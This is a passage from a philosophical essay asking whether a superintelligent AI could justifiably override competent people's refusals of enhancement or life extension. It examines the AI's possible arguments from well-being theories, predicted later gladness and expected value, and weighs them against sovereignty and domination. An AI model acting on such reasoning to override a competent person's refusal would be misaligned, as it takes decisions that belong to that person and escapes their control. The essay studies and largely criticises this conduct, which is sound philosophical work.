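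*Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (Wilkinson 2003) argues that for some important mistakes the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Ruth's case shows how it can fail in both ways. Suppose that at 300 she still believes she should have died at 85, but she loves her friends and her garden. If the constraint applies to each part of her life separately, the override has benefited her, because she endorses nearly all of them. If it applies to her life as a whole, nothing in it benefits her, including her friends. Dworkin leaned toward the second reading. According to *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton 2002), he thought that a person's pursuits don't benefit him, however well he carries them out, if he identifies with a different life he could have led. On that view, an accountant who believes he should have become a priest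 would not benefit from his marriage either.

Wilkinson adds that the constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds. Suppose the rejuvenated Ruth resents what the AI did for thirty years, is glad of it for eight centuries, and decides in her last year that she was right to refuse. If her final view determines whether the override was good for her, eight happy and willing centuries did her no good. If her view during each period determines whether it was good for her in that period, the override was bad for her at first and then good for a very long time, which is roughly what the AI would have predicted when it overrode her.

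Dworkin also allowed that endorsement can come late. A child forced to take piano lessons may later agree that the lessons made his life better, and on Dworkin's view they then did. According to Clayton, Dworkin required the change of mind to come from a reflective appreciation of the merits of different ways of life. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, calls such limits arbitrary. But some limit is necessary, because without one the AI could add a drug to Mei's enhancement that made her approve of whatever had happened to her, and the constraint would permit everything.

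Daniel would easily pass the reflection test, because his values would not have changed and he would see that he had been wrong. Ruth might pass it too, though much of her approval could come from the energy of a young body. Mei's case is hard because, although she would reflect on both ways of life better than she ever could before, the AI would have created the mind doing the reflecting and perhaps some of the values it started from. She would still pass a test based only on the quality of her reflection.

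L. W. Sumner's theory of authentic happiness faces the same difficulty more directly, because it defines well-being by the person's own satisfaction with her life. Sumner requires this satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. Wilkinson notes that, for Sumner, people can genuinely endorse their lives even after indoctrination, so the autonomy requirement has to exclude satisfaction that someone else has produced. It plainly excludes satisfaction produced by the drug. Whether it also excludes an enhanced Mei's approval depends on whether enhancing a mind is more like educating it or programming it, which Sumner's definition does not settle.

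A more modest requirement is easier to defend. Peter Railton wrote that a person's good must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, takes this to mean that her good must engage her feelings, and thinks every theory of well-being should accept this requirement. Lauinger, in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, describes theories that add a similar requirement to an objective list, so that something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she has some favorable attitude toward it. These theories explain why friendship does little for someone who is indifferent to it. They support Ruth's refusal only as long as she is indifferent to rejuvenated life, and she would probably enjoy much of it.

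### What a refuser would miss

The AI must also compare the enhanced life with the best life it could give someone who refuses, and that life might be very good. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where superintelligence has solved the practical problems. In his review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that the end of paid work worries Bostrom less than what he calls deep redundancy, when machines do everything better than people can. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could teach them skills without study.

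Enhancement would not solve this problem for Mei. She would be far more capable but still unnecessary, because the AI would outdo her at everything she tried. Her refusal might even leave her with more to do. Bostrom points out that people climb Everest although they could hire a helicopter, and an unenhanced Mei could learn Mandarin in the same spirit. The AI could also set her challenges suited to her abilities, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. She would have health, leisure, friends and games, and she could love what is good in the world, which can be enough for a meaningful life on Bostrom's theory.

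By refusing, Mei would mostly miss out on experience and understanding. Enhanced people could feel more intensely and appreciate art that no present human could follow. This is a real loss according to hedonism and most objective-list theories, but Mei already has a good life and would be missing extra goods. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against meaning, and an AI would need to know that before it could say how much better off enhancement would make her.

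Ruth's alternative is death, so the gap is much wider, though it may be smaller than nine hundred years suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a few decades of study might exhaust Shakespeare, but a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. If Ruth lives mainly for discovery, her later centuries would add less and less. The AI could enlarge her mind to keep the world interesting, but that would be another enhancement she has not agreed to.

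Bostrom also mentions zones without utopia's protections, where a climber who falls really dies. The reviewer wonders whether this world would have communities like the Amish that grow their own food, knowing they will go hungry if the crop fails. That would suit some refusers better than living as guests in a world built for other minds. If such places exist, an AI that compares enhancement only with an unenhanced life on the margins of utopia will overestimate how much an override would benefit these refusers.

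### When the AI is unsure which theory is right

Suppose the AI has studied all this and still gives some probability to several theories. It might multiply each theory's verdict by its probability and add up the results, as it would with uncertain facts. Say it gives a 30 percent probability to hedonism, with each of Ruth's 900 extra years worth one point, and 70 percent to a theory on which prolonging her life against her convictions makes it worse. Hedonism contributes 0.3 × 900 = 270 points. The other theory's contribution depends on how many hedonist points that harm is worth.

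| Harm of the override on the second theory | Expected value of overriding Ruth | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 270 - 35 = +235 | Overrides |
| about 386 points | 0 | Indifferent |
| 600 points | 270 - 420 = -150 | Defers |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but the answer changes with the exchange rate between years of pleasure and violated convictions. Neither theory provides that rate, and asking Ruth does not provide it either. She may say that no number of pleasant years would make up for the violation, and if the AI takes her literally, even a tiny chance that the second theory is true is enough to decide against an override. A large enough benefit can likewise decide in favor of one. If rejuvenation offered a million years, a 1 percent chance that hedonism is true would be worth 10,000 points, which would outweigh a 600-point harm.

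If the AI acts only on the most likely theory, the result depends on how it divides theories up. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that life-satisfaction theories, including Sumner's, are really theories about desires for one's life as a whole. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 30 percent to hedonism, 20 percent to an objective list theory, and 25 percent each to Sumner's theory and the whole-life desire theory. If it counts the last two separately, hedonism is the most likely and the AI rejuvenates Ruth. If Plant is right, they are one theory with a probability of 50 percent, which favors leaving her alone, at least given her present desires.

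A third method weights each theory only by its probability, however large the values it assigns. In the first example, this gives 0.3 for overriding Ruth and 0.7 against, so the AI defers. The drawback is that a theory on which the choice is trivial counts as much as an equally probable theory on which it is momentous. This method is still the safest of the three for an agent that could do something irreversible to millions of people based on one doubtful exchange rate between theories.

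Uncertainty about which theory of well-being is correct gives the AI a stronger reason to honor Mei's refusal than Ruth's, because Mei can still accept the offer years from now and Ruth may be dead by then. Hedonists and list theorists count a year's delay for Mei as a small loss, while desire theorists may count an override as a grave and permanent one, so the AI does better to wait under almost any way of weighing these theories against each other.

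## Whether being glad afterwards justifies an override

The AI could try to settle the dispute about well-being by asking Mei herself, though only after it has enhanced her. It predicts that she would be glad. Its argument might go like this:

1. If the AI enhances Mei, she will be glad that it did.
2. The enhanced Mei will know both lives, while the present Mei knows only one.
3. When two people disagree about which of two lives is better, we should believe the one who knows both.
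4. So the enhanced life is better for Mei, and the AI should enhance her.

Mill ranked pleasures in much this way in *Utilitarianism*. He held that one pleasure is better than another if almost everyone who knows both prefers it, and that a fool who disagrees with Socrates knows only his own side of the question. Mill's principle of liberty would rule out the last step, but the first three premises also have problems.

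### Choosing to become a vampire

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it. They tell her that they drink only the blood of farm animals, that their lives have a new purpose, and that they wouldn't go back if they could. When she asks what it is like, they say a human could not understand. Paul thinks she cannot choose by comparing what the two lives would be like, because she knows only one of them. Her friends' enthusiasm is a doubtful guide, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

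Paul calls this a transformative experience. It teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and it also changes what she cares about or who she is. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does only the first. Paul thinks having a first child can do both. A cochlear implant, a device that lets some deaf people hear, can also do both to a man who has built his life around the Deaf community. Enhancement would do both to Mei, to an extreme degree. Rejuvenation would be a milder case for Ruth because she has already been 25, though nobody knows what it is like to be 300.

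Standard decision theory tells a person to choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose Mei values the life she has at 70, and that enhancement would go very well for her with probability 0.8 and only fairly well with probability 0.2. It is then worth

0.8 × V(very well) + 0.2 × V(fairly well).

The AI can tell her the probabilities, but she cannot assign values to the two lives because she does not know what either would be like. Similarly, in Paul's breakfast example, someone who has never tasted durian cannot choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers.

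Mei could guess instead. If she thinks the enhanced life is equally likely to be worth 20, 60 or 100 to her, its expected value is 60, and she should refuse. The AI will say it can estimate that value more accurately than she can by guessing.

### What the AI's prediction adds

An AI that knew a traveler's tastes could tell her that she would rate durian 8 out of 10 and pineapple 6. She still wouldn't know what durian tastes like, but she would know enough to choose between the two. Eating durian would not change what she wants from food, so she can treat the 8 as a forecast of her own opinion.

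Suppose the AI tells Mei that she would rate her enhanced life at 90, so she now knows how satisfied the enhanced Mei would be. But the enhanced Mei would be judging by different values, and Mei still has to decide whether to go by them now. In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom explores these questions through an argument with a vampire, mainly about how far data on other people should guide such a choice. Even perfect data and predictions would not solve Mei's problem, because part of it is deciding whose judgment to trust.

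Paul concedes that people could choose using only impersonal facts, such as how most people respond to an experience, but she finds this unsatisfying for decisions about one's own life. She recommends asking whether one wants to discover who one would become. Mei has already answered no. The AI can't correct her answer by describing the person she would become, because Paul's question is about what Mei wants now.

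Mei may still be unwise to refuse, but the AI can't say she miscalculated, because she had no values to calculate with.

### Gladness that comes from attachment

People often choose something because they expect to be glad they did, and this reasoning is often sound. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she will be glad tomorrow that she worked. A fourteen-year-old girl might reason in the same way that if she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman agrees that the girl's prediction is correct and that her later preference would be reasonable. She still thinks the girl should wait, because the girl's life would go much better if she did.

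Harman suggests that this kind of reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, you should prefer something now if you can foresee that you will reasonably prefer it later, when you are no worse informed and no worse at judging value. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change between Monday and Friday, so a better-informed later self is a kind of expert. But a mother's preference for having had her child is reasonable because she loves him, and the girl does not love him yet. The AI's third premise treats Mei's future preference as if it were a belief.

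Harman lists several ways that later gladness can fail to show a choice was right. The gladness may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last two would probably apply to Mei. After the enhancement she would have friends and projects that she could not have had before, and she might find it hard to imagine having been content without them.

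Another of Harman's examples is closer to Mei's situation. A woman who likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more obedient, and that she would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this is not a good reason to enlist.

The AI might answer that the enhanced Mei would be far more glad than the unenhanced Mei could ever be. Harman also addresses this argument with a case. A mother of four can barely support her family, and a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. She should still not have the child, because her greater gladness would come from love producing stronger feelings than prudence does.

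In Harman's cases, something besides the gladness, such as the girl's lost education, shows that the choice was bad. The AI thinks it has independent evidence that enhancement would be good for Mei. If that evidence is strong, it supports enhancement by itself, and her gladness adds little. If the evidence is inconclusive, as the disagreement among theories of well-being suggests, gladness that comes from new attachments can't make it conclusive.

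### A judge the treatment has made

Suppose the AI has already enhanced 1,000 volunteers, and 990 of them say that they would do it again. *Transformative Treatments*, by Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy, explains why results like this are hard to interpret. It imagines psychologists who divide undergraduates at random into two groups and ask them all how they feel about becoming vampires. A vampire then bites everyone in one group. Later, the unbitten students feel as they did before, while all the bitten ones report richer lives and no wish to go back. The psychologists would be wrong to conclude that the bitten students had secretly wanted to be vampires, because the bite replaced their preferences.

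A treatment can create a preference or reveal one that someone already had, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Paul and Healy give a more ordinary example, based on real research into whether studying economics makes students more selfish. Researchers who assign students to the course at random can show that it caused a change, but not whether it indoctrinated the students or helped them make choices they had always wanted to make. Measuring selfishness beforehand and comparing students with similar scores gives a more precise estimate of the effect, but does not explain it. Asking the students doesn't settle the question either. Those who say they now think more clearly may have absorbed an ideology, and those who say the course changed them may not want to admit how foolish they used to be.

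Comparing people's answers before and after a treatment also assumes that the same people are judging both times. If the treatment replaces their core preferences, the second questionnaire might as well have gone to a different group. The 990 approvals would then show that enhanced people like being enhanced, which Mei could accept without changing her mind.

Paul and Healy describe limits on experiments in social science that a superintelligence might not share. It might examine Mei's mind and find out whether she already has a wish for greater intelligence that fear is hiding from her. If she does, her later gladness would be evidence of what she wants now. But the AI knows that she refuses because she values the person she is. If it looked more closely, it would probably find that the enhancement would replace her preferences, so its extra knowledge would weaken the argument from her gladness.

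### Sour grapes

People also sometimes adjust their preferences to fit whatever has happened to them. The social theorist Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Arneson's slave, who has learned to ask only for a little rest, has adaptive preferences.

The AI might object that Mei likes her ordinary mind only because she has never had another, but Mei, like Ruth, is turning down something she could have. The enhanced Mei would be more like the fox, at least if she couldn't go back. If the AI offered to reverse the enhancement, she would presumably decline. Paul's vampires would presumably decline to become human again too, so her answer wouldn't by itself justify the override.

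The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 to using this idea against disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are. Someone who dismisses a deaf woman's preference for her own life as sour grapes has already assumed that a hearing life is better, which is what she disputes. Harman thinks a deaf adult's preference is reasonable but does not show that deafness is as good as hearing. She admits that her view that deafness is worse is controversial.

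Barnes's reply applies to Mei's contentment both with and without enhancement. The AI can't dismiss her current contentment as adaptation without first assuming that enhancement is better. By the same reasoning, Mei can't dismiss the contentment she would feel after enhancement merely because she dislikes the idea of becoming that person.

### Glad either way

Suppose the AI also predicts that if it leaves Mei alone, she will go on liking the person she is, and at sixty she will be glad that she refused. Reasoning from gladness then supports leaving her alone as strongly as it supports enhancing her. Harman points out that such reasoning must go wrong somewhere in these cases, because it leads to two incompatible conclusions.

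The AI's second premise is that only the enhanced Mei knows both lives, but that knowledge would not make her a neutral judge. As Sobel argued about ideal advisers, living one life can leave a person unable to judge another without bias.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that when governments steer people's choices, they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think a measure of welfare might break the tie, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives on one scale.

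Even if Mei would be glad either way, the AI could still choose wrongly. Harman's fourteen-year-old would also be glad either way, but Harman argues that it would be unreasonable for her to conceive now. Even when both options are reasonable, the person whose life it is normally gets to choose between them. For example, the fact that a man would be happy as either a baker or a carpenter doesn't entitle his father to choose for him.

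The argument from later gladness would be stronger if Mei were going to regret refusing. For example, her friends might all enhance themselves, and she might no longer be able to follow their conversations. Harman considers the principle that people should do whatever they would be glad to have done and would regret not having done. None of Harman's examples refute it, though she leaves open whether others could. But if Mei regretted refusing, she could still accept the offer.

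The symmetry fails in Ruth's case. If the AI leaves her alone, she may be glad during her last months that she refused, but if it rejuvenates her, she would have centuries in which to approve. A test that counts later approval will therefore almost always favor keeping people alive, because only the living can approve. That bias comes from the test itself, so the AI can learn little from the result about whether Ruth is right that her life is near its proper length.

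### Weighing one self against another

If Mei would be glad either way, the AI can still ask how much the enhanced Mei and the unenhanced Mei would like each life. The ratings below are out of 100.

| | Rated by the unenhanced Mei | Rated by the enhanced Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced life | 70 | 20 |
| Enhanced life | 30 | 90 |

Each Mei prefers her own life, the first by 70 to 30 and the second by 90 to 20.

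Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) considers the opposite case, in which someone will disapprove of whatever she chooses: if she marries, she will wish she were single, and if she stays single, she will wish she were married. Bykvist concludes that what counts is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. Applied to Mei, this means ignoring the 20 and the 30 and comparing 70 with 90, which favors enhancement.

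In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) agrees that gladness involves the wrong comparison, and he illustrates this with a choice between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and she gets the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes her hate them both, the chocolate slightly less, and she gets the chocolate. With the first menu she will wish she had the chocolate, and with the second she will be glad she doesn't have the sorbet. She should obviously choose the first, because she will love what she eats. Similarly, an enhanced Mei who rated her new life at 40 and her old one at 10 would be glad of the enhancement, though she would like her life much less than Mei likes hers now.

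The desserts also illustrate Bykvist's warning in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that incoherence can result if preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us. The diner prefers chocolate whichever pill she takes, so on that view the dessert she hates would be better for her than the one she loves.

Unlike Bykvist, Pettigrew also counts the self who is making the decision. In one of his examples, a reader will be equally happy with a spy thriller or a romantic novel once she reads it, but she strongly prefers the romance now. Pettigrew thinks this preference breaks the tie. He proposes that a person should rate each option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value the result. If Mei gives her present and future selves equal weight, she should refuse, because the unenhanced life scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 70 =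 70 and the enhanced life scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 60.

| Weight on the future self | Unenhanced life | Enhanced life | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70 | 45 | Refuse |
| 50% | 70 | 60 | Refuse |
| about 67% | 70 | 70 | Equal |
| 90% | 70 | 84 | Accept |
| 100% (Bykvist) | 70 | 90 | Accept |

The AI could argue for 90 percent or more because the enhanced Mei would live so many more years. Pettigrew thinks a person may reasonably give less weight to future selves whose values are far from her own. He describes Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the commitment now, because the retired Fernando's values are so unlike his present ones.

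This approach can also stop the AI from justifying enhancement simply by making Mei ecstatic. If the enhanced Mei would rate her life at 900, even a 25 percent weight on her rating would give the enhanced life a score of about 248. But a rating that extreme is further from Mei's present values, so on Pettigrew's view it should get less weight. Mei should still refuse if the weight falls below about 4.6 percent. Whether it falls that far depends on how quickly the weight shrinks as values move apart.

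Past selves can change the result too. Suppose that at fifteen Mei dreamed of being a great mathematician and would have rated the enhanced life at 90 and the unenhanced one at 40. If her fifteen-year-old self gets 20 percent of the weight and her present and future selves get 40 percent each, the enhanced life scores 66 and the unenhanced life 64. The total would then favor overriding her refusal because of a dream she gave up years ago.

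Pettigrew asks how a person should choose on behalf of her own changing selves, and his weights partly reflect how close she feels to them. If the AI sets the weights for her, it can make the calculation favor or oppose an override. The calculation also assumes that a 90 from the enhanced Mei means more satisfaction than a 70 from the present one, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare ratings across selves. Pettigrew imagines a novelist who knows that writing her book would raise her standards until the book disappointed her. An enhanced Mei might likewise lead a richer life and rate it lower.

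### When later approval counts

Parents rely on later approval when they make a child take piano lessons, as in Ronald Dworkin's example. This is reasonable partly because a young child has few settled values to replace, and partly because an adult has to decide for the child anyway. Neither reason applies to Mei.

An adult's later approval can also count when he already wants the change in values that would produce it. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness so much that he considers joking with his friends a waste of time. Giang wishes he cared a little more about frivolity, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. If he later enjoys being less serious, his approval fits what he already wanted. Mei likes being who she is, but she would be in a similar position if she had refused out of nervousness while wishing she were the sort of person who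 would say yes.

Predicted approval carries the most weight in Daniel's case because his gladness would come from learning that he had been wrong about a fact, not from a new attachment or a change in his values. If he refused and later learned the truth, he would probably regret refusing. His predicted approval is therefore good evidence that the enhancement would benefit him, but it is not consent.

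## Why overriding a competent refusal may be wrong even when it helps

Suppose the AI is right that Mei is competent, that enhancement would make her life go better, and that nobody else would gain or lose by it. Enhancing her anyway would be hard paternalism, which means interfering with someone for her own good even though her choice is informed, competent and voluntary. Philosophers have given several accounts of why that is wrong. Most of these philosophers had human paternalists in mind, and some of their accounts fail when the paternalist really does judge better.

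Mill's account depends mostly on knowledge. He thought that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. Neither claim holds for Mei's AI. Mill also thought that people develop judgment by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, but the AI could reply that an enhanced Mei would have far more judgment to develop.

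Mill also wrote that in matters that concern only himself, a person's independence is "of right, absolute", and that he is sovereign over his own body and mind. This sounds independent of who knows best, but Mill said he would not appeal to any right independent of utility. He defended this right because he thought respecting it did the most good, and whether it does depends largely on how often would-be helpers are mistaken.

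### Whether a true belief can insult

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong trace the wrong of paternalism to the paternalist's attitude. On Shiffrin's account, he substitutes his judgment for another adult's on a matter within her control because he thinks his is, or is likely to be, better in some respect. Quong emphasizes the paternalist's low opinion of her ability to choose well. Both think he treats an adult like a child, which is disrespectful even if it does her good.

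The AI does rate Mei's ability to make this choice below its own, but we are assuming that it is right. A chess player has no reason to feel insulted when a computer rates its moves above hers, and nobody would want an AI to believe something false about Mei out of politeness.

Perhaps the insult lies in acting on the belief that you know better. *Identity Threat* describes Tina, who thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing what Ursula should study, and interferes with the choice. Ursula may admit that Tina would choose more wisely, but she is unlikely to admit that Tina is her moral superior, entitled to guide her life. Mei can likewise concede that the AI is wiser than she is about everything and still resent being enhanced.

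This seems right, but it changes the complaint. Ursula resents Tina's interference because the choice was Ursula's, and she could resent it just as much if Tina admired her judgment. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018) makes a similar point about substituting one's judgment for someone else's. When a hockey coach substitutes one left winger for another, the second player takes nothing that belonged to the first. Substituting judgments is objectionable only if the decision properly belonged to the other person. Fox (2019) concludes that the insult in paternalism is just an acute lack of recognition respect, roughly a failure to consider someone's standing as a person when deciding how to treat her. People can show that lack of respect in many other ways.

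The AI could also override Mei without criticizing her judgment. It might agree that she has chosen exactly as someone with her values should, and enhance her anyway because the enhanced Mei would be much happier. That seems at least as bad as overriding her because she made a mistake. But if overriding a refusal were wrong only because it expressed a low opinion of the person's judgment, this would not be wrong.

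Groll defended an account of this kind in 2012. He imagined Eleanor, an employer who bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her workers' own good, even though they all oppose it. Another employer, Zella, imposes the same ban after her workers ask for it. Neither woman thinks she needs her workers' permission, but Groll thought only Eleanor did wrong, because she acted on the belief that their judgment needed correcting. He admitted that he had not explained why acting on such a belief is wrong when the belief is justified. By 2018, criticisms by David Enoch and Peter de Marneffe had more or less persuaded him to abandon the insult view.

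### Whose decision it is

Joel Feinberg held that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must decide what happens to it, for better or worse, as long as he does not directly violate other people's interests. On this account, paternalism can be wrong even when the paternalist is neither ignorant nor disrespectful. Countries have a similar claim to run their own affairs. A government that manages its railways badly keeps the right to run them even if a neighboring country would manage them well.

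Groll explains how this kind of authority should affect someone else's reasoning by comparing two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob is competent, while Carl is confused about where he is and suspects his doctor of conspiracies. Carl's surrogate might still respect his refusal because forcing surgery on him would be traumatic, or because getting his own way is good for him. Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive" in this case because it settles a judgment about what is good for him. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", meaning that the doctor has no such judgment to make because the decision is Bob's.

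Suppose Bob's doctor reasons about him as the surrogate reasons about Carl, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Groll imagines Bob protesting that it was not her decision to make. Bob gets the outcome he wanted, and gets it because he wanted it, but the doctor has still failed to respect him. An AI would treat Mei the same way if it told her that it had weighed everything and decided to leave her alone because overriding her refusal would upset her too much.

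A refusal loses its value as evidence once the AI knows more than the refuser does, but it keeps its authority. Groll points out that it makes no sense to say, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," whereas it does make sense to say, "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demand gives me a reason to do it." A guest who knows that her host would enjoy another hour of company still has to leave when he asks her to.

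Feinberg's principle needs a boundary between a person's own affairs and everyone else's, but almost nothing concerns only one person. Mei's enhancement would affect her friends and her employer. In his 2018 chapter, Groll avoids the problem by asking why the other party is acting. In his example, Rob hides his friend Fatima's car keys so that she can't go to a very loud concert and damage her hearing. This violates her property rights, but Groll thinks Rob would still wrong her if the only available car were his and he hid his own keys for the same reason. He argues that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's good, unless they authorize someone else to do so.

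On this view, gifts and surprise parties are normally fine because people assume others welcome them. Couples give each other broad permission to look after one another. The AI could perhaps assume similar permission before it has asked Mei, at least for small kindnesses, but not after she has refused.

The right Groll describes would not protect Mei if the AI enhanced her mainly because the world needs better mathematicians. That motive would not be paternalistic, just as Eleanor would not be paternalistic if she banned trans fats to reduce her costs. Mei would then have to appeal to her ordinary right over her own body, which protects her whatever the AI's motive.

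### The price of sovereignty

Consider Oskar, who is 30, enjoys his life and hopes for many more years of it. He has an inherited condition that will kill him this month. One painless injection would cure it and also stop him aging, so he could expect to live to about 1,000. He understands and believes all this, but he refuses because he doesn't want to owe his life to a machine. He admits this is not a very deep reason.

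If Oskar's sovereignty is absolute, the AI may argue with him until his last hour but must then let him die, even though he loses about 970 years of life. If a million people refuse for similar reasons, together they lose nearly a billion years. A small difference in ability could also decide whether Oskar lives, because the AI would be allowed to save him if he fell just short of competence. Feinberg's account implies only that the choice was Oskar's, not that he is better off dead or that his loss is small.

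Groll thinks hard paternalism is always wrong in one respect, but that other considerations may sometimes outweigh that wrong, so he does not claim that the right is absolute. A large enough benefit might outweigh it, but it is hard to decide how large the benefit must be. Doctors already let a competent 20-year-old Jehovah's Witness die rather than give her a blood transfusion, although she may lose sixty years of life. If they are right, the threshold must be higher than that. But Ruth is giving up about 900 years, which might exceed it. If the right to refuse depends on how much the refuser would gain, people have less right to decline better offers, and a superintelligence can keep improving its offers.

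A threshold could instead depend on how badly off the refusal would leave someone. This would protect Mei's refusal, since she would still have an ordinary healthy life. It does not distinguish Oskar from the Witness, because both would die young. Most people probably feel that the Witness has a better claim to have her refusal honored, because she has lived by her faith and Oskar is throwing away a life he loves over a minor dislike. But an AI that honored her refusal and not his would be deciding which reasons are good enough, and it could then examine Ruth's reasons too.

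### The case for overriding

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people overrate autonomy, because they often do things that prevent them from living as they want to. They want long, healthy lives but eat food that makes them ill, and many smokers wish they had never started. Conly defends coercing people for their own good in such cases.

Her argument has force in Oskar's case. He wants to go on living, and his refusal defeats that aim for the sake of something he cares about much less. A friend who let him die to spare him an unwanted injection might seem to care more about a principle than about Oskar. The argument gives much less support for overriding Mei or Ruth, because their refusals serve their aims. Mei wants to remain the person she is, and Ruth wants her life to end at about its present length.

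Another view supports interference in more cases. If autonomy is one good among others, as Arneson thinks, a large enough gain in other goods can outweigh its loss. Most people already accept some trades of this kind, such as seat belt laws. But a seat belt law doesn't change the driver's mind or values. The AI would change Mei's, and on this view it could justify doing so by adding benefits until they outweighed her loss of autonomy.

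In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues the opposite, that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy. He fears that even an artificial general intelligence acting in humanity's best interests would in effect place everyone under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't. He compares its promises with American slaveholders' claims that their slaves were happy, and replies that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. That reply doesn't work here, because we are assuming that Mei's later happiness would be real. His position is also too strong as a claim about value, since people give up some autonomy for other goods when they join an army. But they make that trade themselves, and Mei objects to the AI making it for her.

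The disagreement partly depends on where a right to decide comes from. Groll mentions two possibilities without choosing between them. The right might exist because it protects something important to people's lives, in which case an AI could conclude that it protects nothing important in Oskar's case. Or it might be a basic right that adults have because they can set their own ends, as a Kantian would say. A right of this kind does not weaken as the AI's judgment improves, but its defenders have less to say to someone who thinks Oskar should live. Sovereignty therefore explains what is wrong with overriding Mei better than Mill's argument or the insult accounts do, but accepting it in Oskar's case means accepting a terrible loss because of a conviction that not everyone shares.

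### A power that never interferes

An AI might wrong Mei even if it never overrides her. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his definition that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of her choices, with impunity and at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) uses another of Pettit's examples, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but keeps hold of the reins.

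Bob's doctor could easily sedate him and operate, but she does not dominate him in this way, because she can't do it with impunity. She would risk losing her license and going to prison. Mei has no similar protection, because no court could punish a superintelligence unwilling to accept it. Pettit also regards benevolent interference as domination when it follows the helper's view of a person's interests instead of the person's own. On his view, then, Mei is unfree even while the AI respects her refusal, and so is Ruth's neighbor who happily accepted every enhancement.

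An AI could be designed to consider each refusal afresh and always decide to honor it, or to follow a fixed constraint under which a competent refusal ends the matter, whatever the AI concludes about the person's good. Mei gets the same result either way, but under the first design that result depends on the AI continuing to judge in her favor, while under the second her own decision determines it.

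That difference matters on Pettit's theory. On an interpretation that Luck quotes, power over someone is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably give her control over its use. If Mei's refusal reliably stops the AI, she has that control, at least over enhancement. Luck also notes that, for Pettit, freedom from domination comes in degrees. A constraint that covers only this choice therefore still makes her freer, even if the AI dominates her in other choices.

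But the constraint has to be more than a promise. If the AI can remove it, Mei still depends on the AI's goodwill, and if its makers can remove it, she depends on theirs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares the problem with central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. People might have the formal power to override a superintelligence but be unable to use that power because it is so much more capable than they are. On that argument, the domination comes from the gap in ability, so reforming institutions would not remove it.

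Perhaps the AI could be unable even to want to override Mei and still be a full agent. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. But Mei might still not feel entirely free. She would be safe because of the AI's character, as a child is safe with a decent adult, and no one could enforce that safety if its character changed. A binding constraint therefore reduces the AI's domination of Mei more than a habit of deferring to her does, but doesn't end it.

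Luck doubts that people should want to be free from all domination. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by technology, sets out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten its luxuries. A friendly superintelligence would step in, but only if it were able to act against human interests. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons. His example is persuasive, but the humans in it are about to kill others, and an AI could be able to stop them without being able to enhance Mei for her own good.

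### When refusal endangers others

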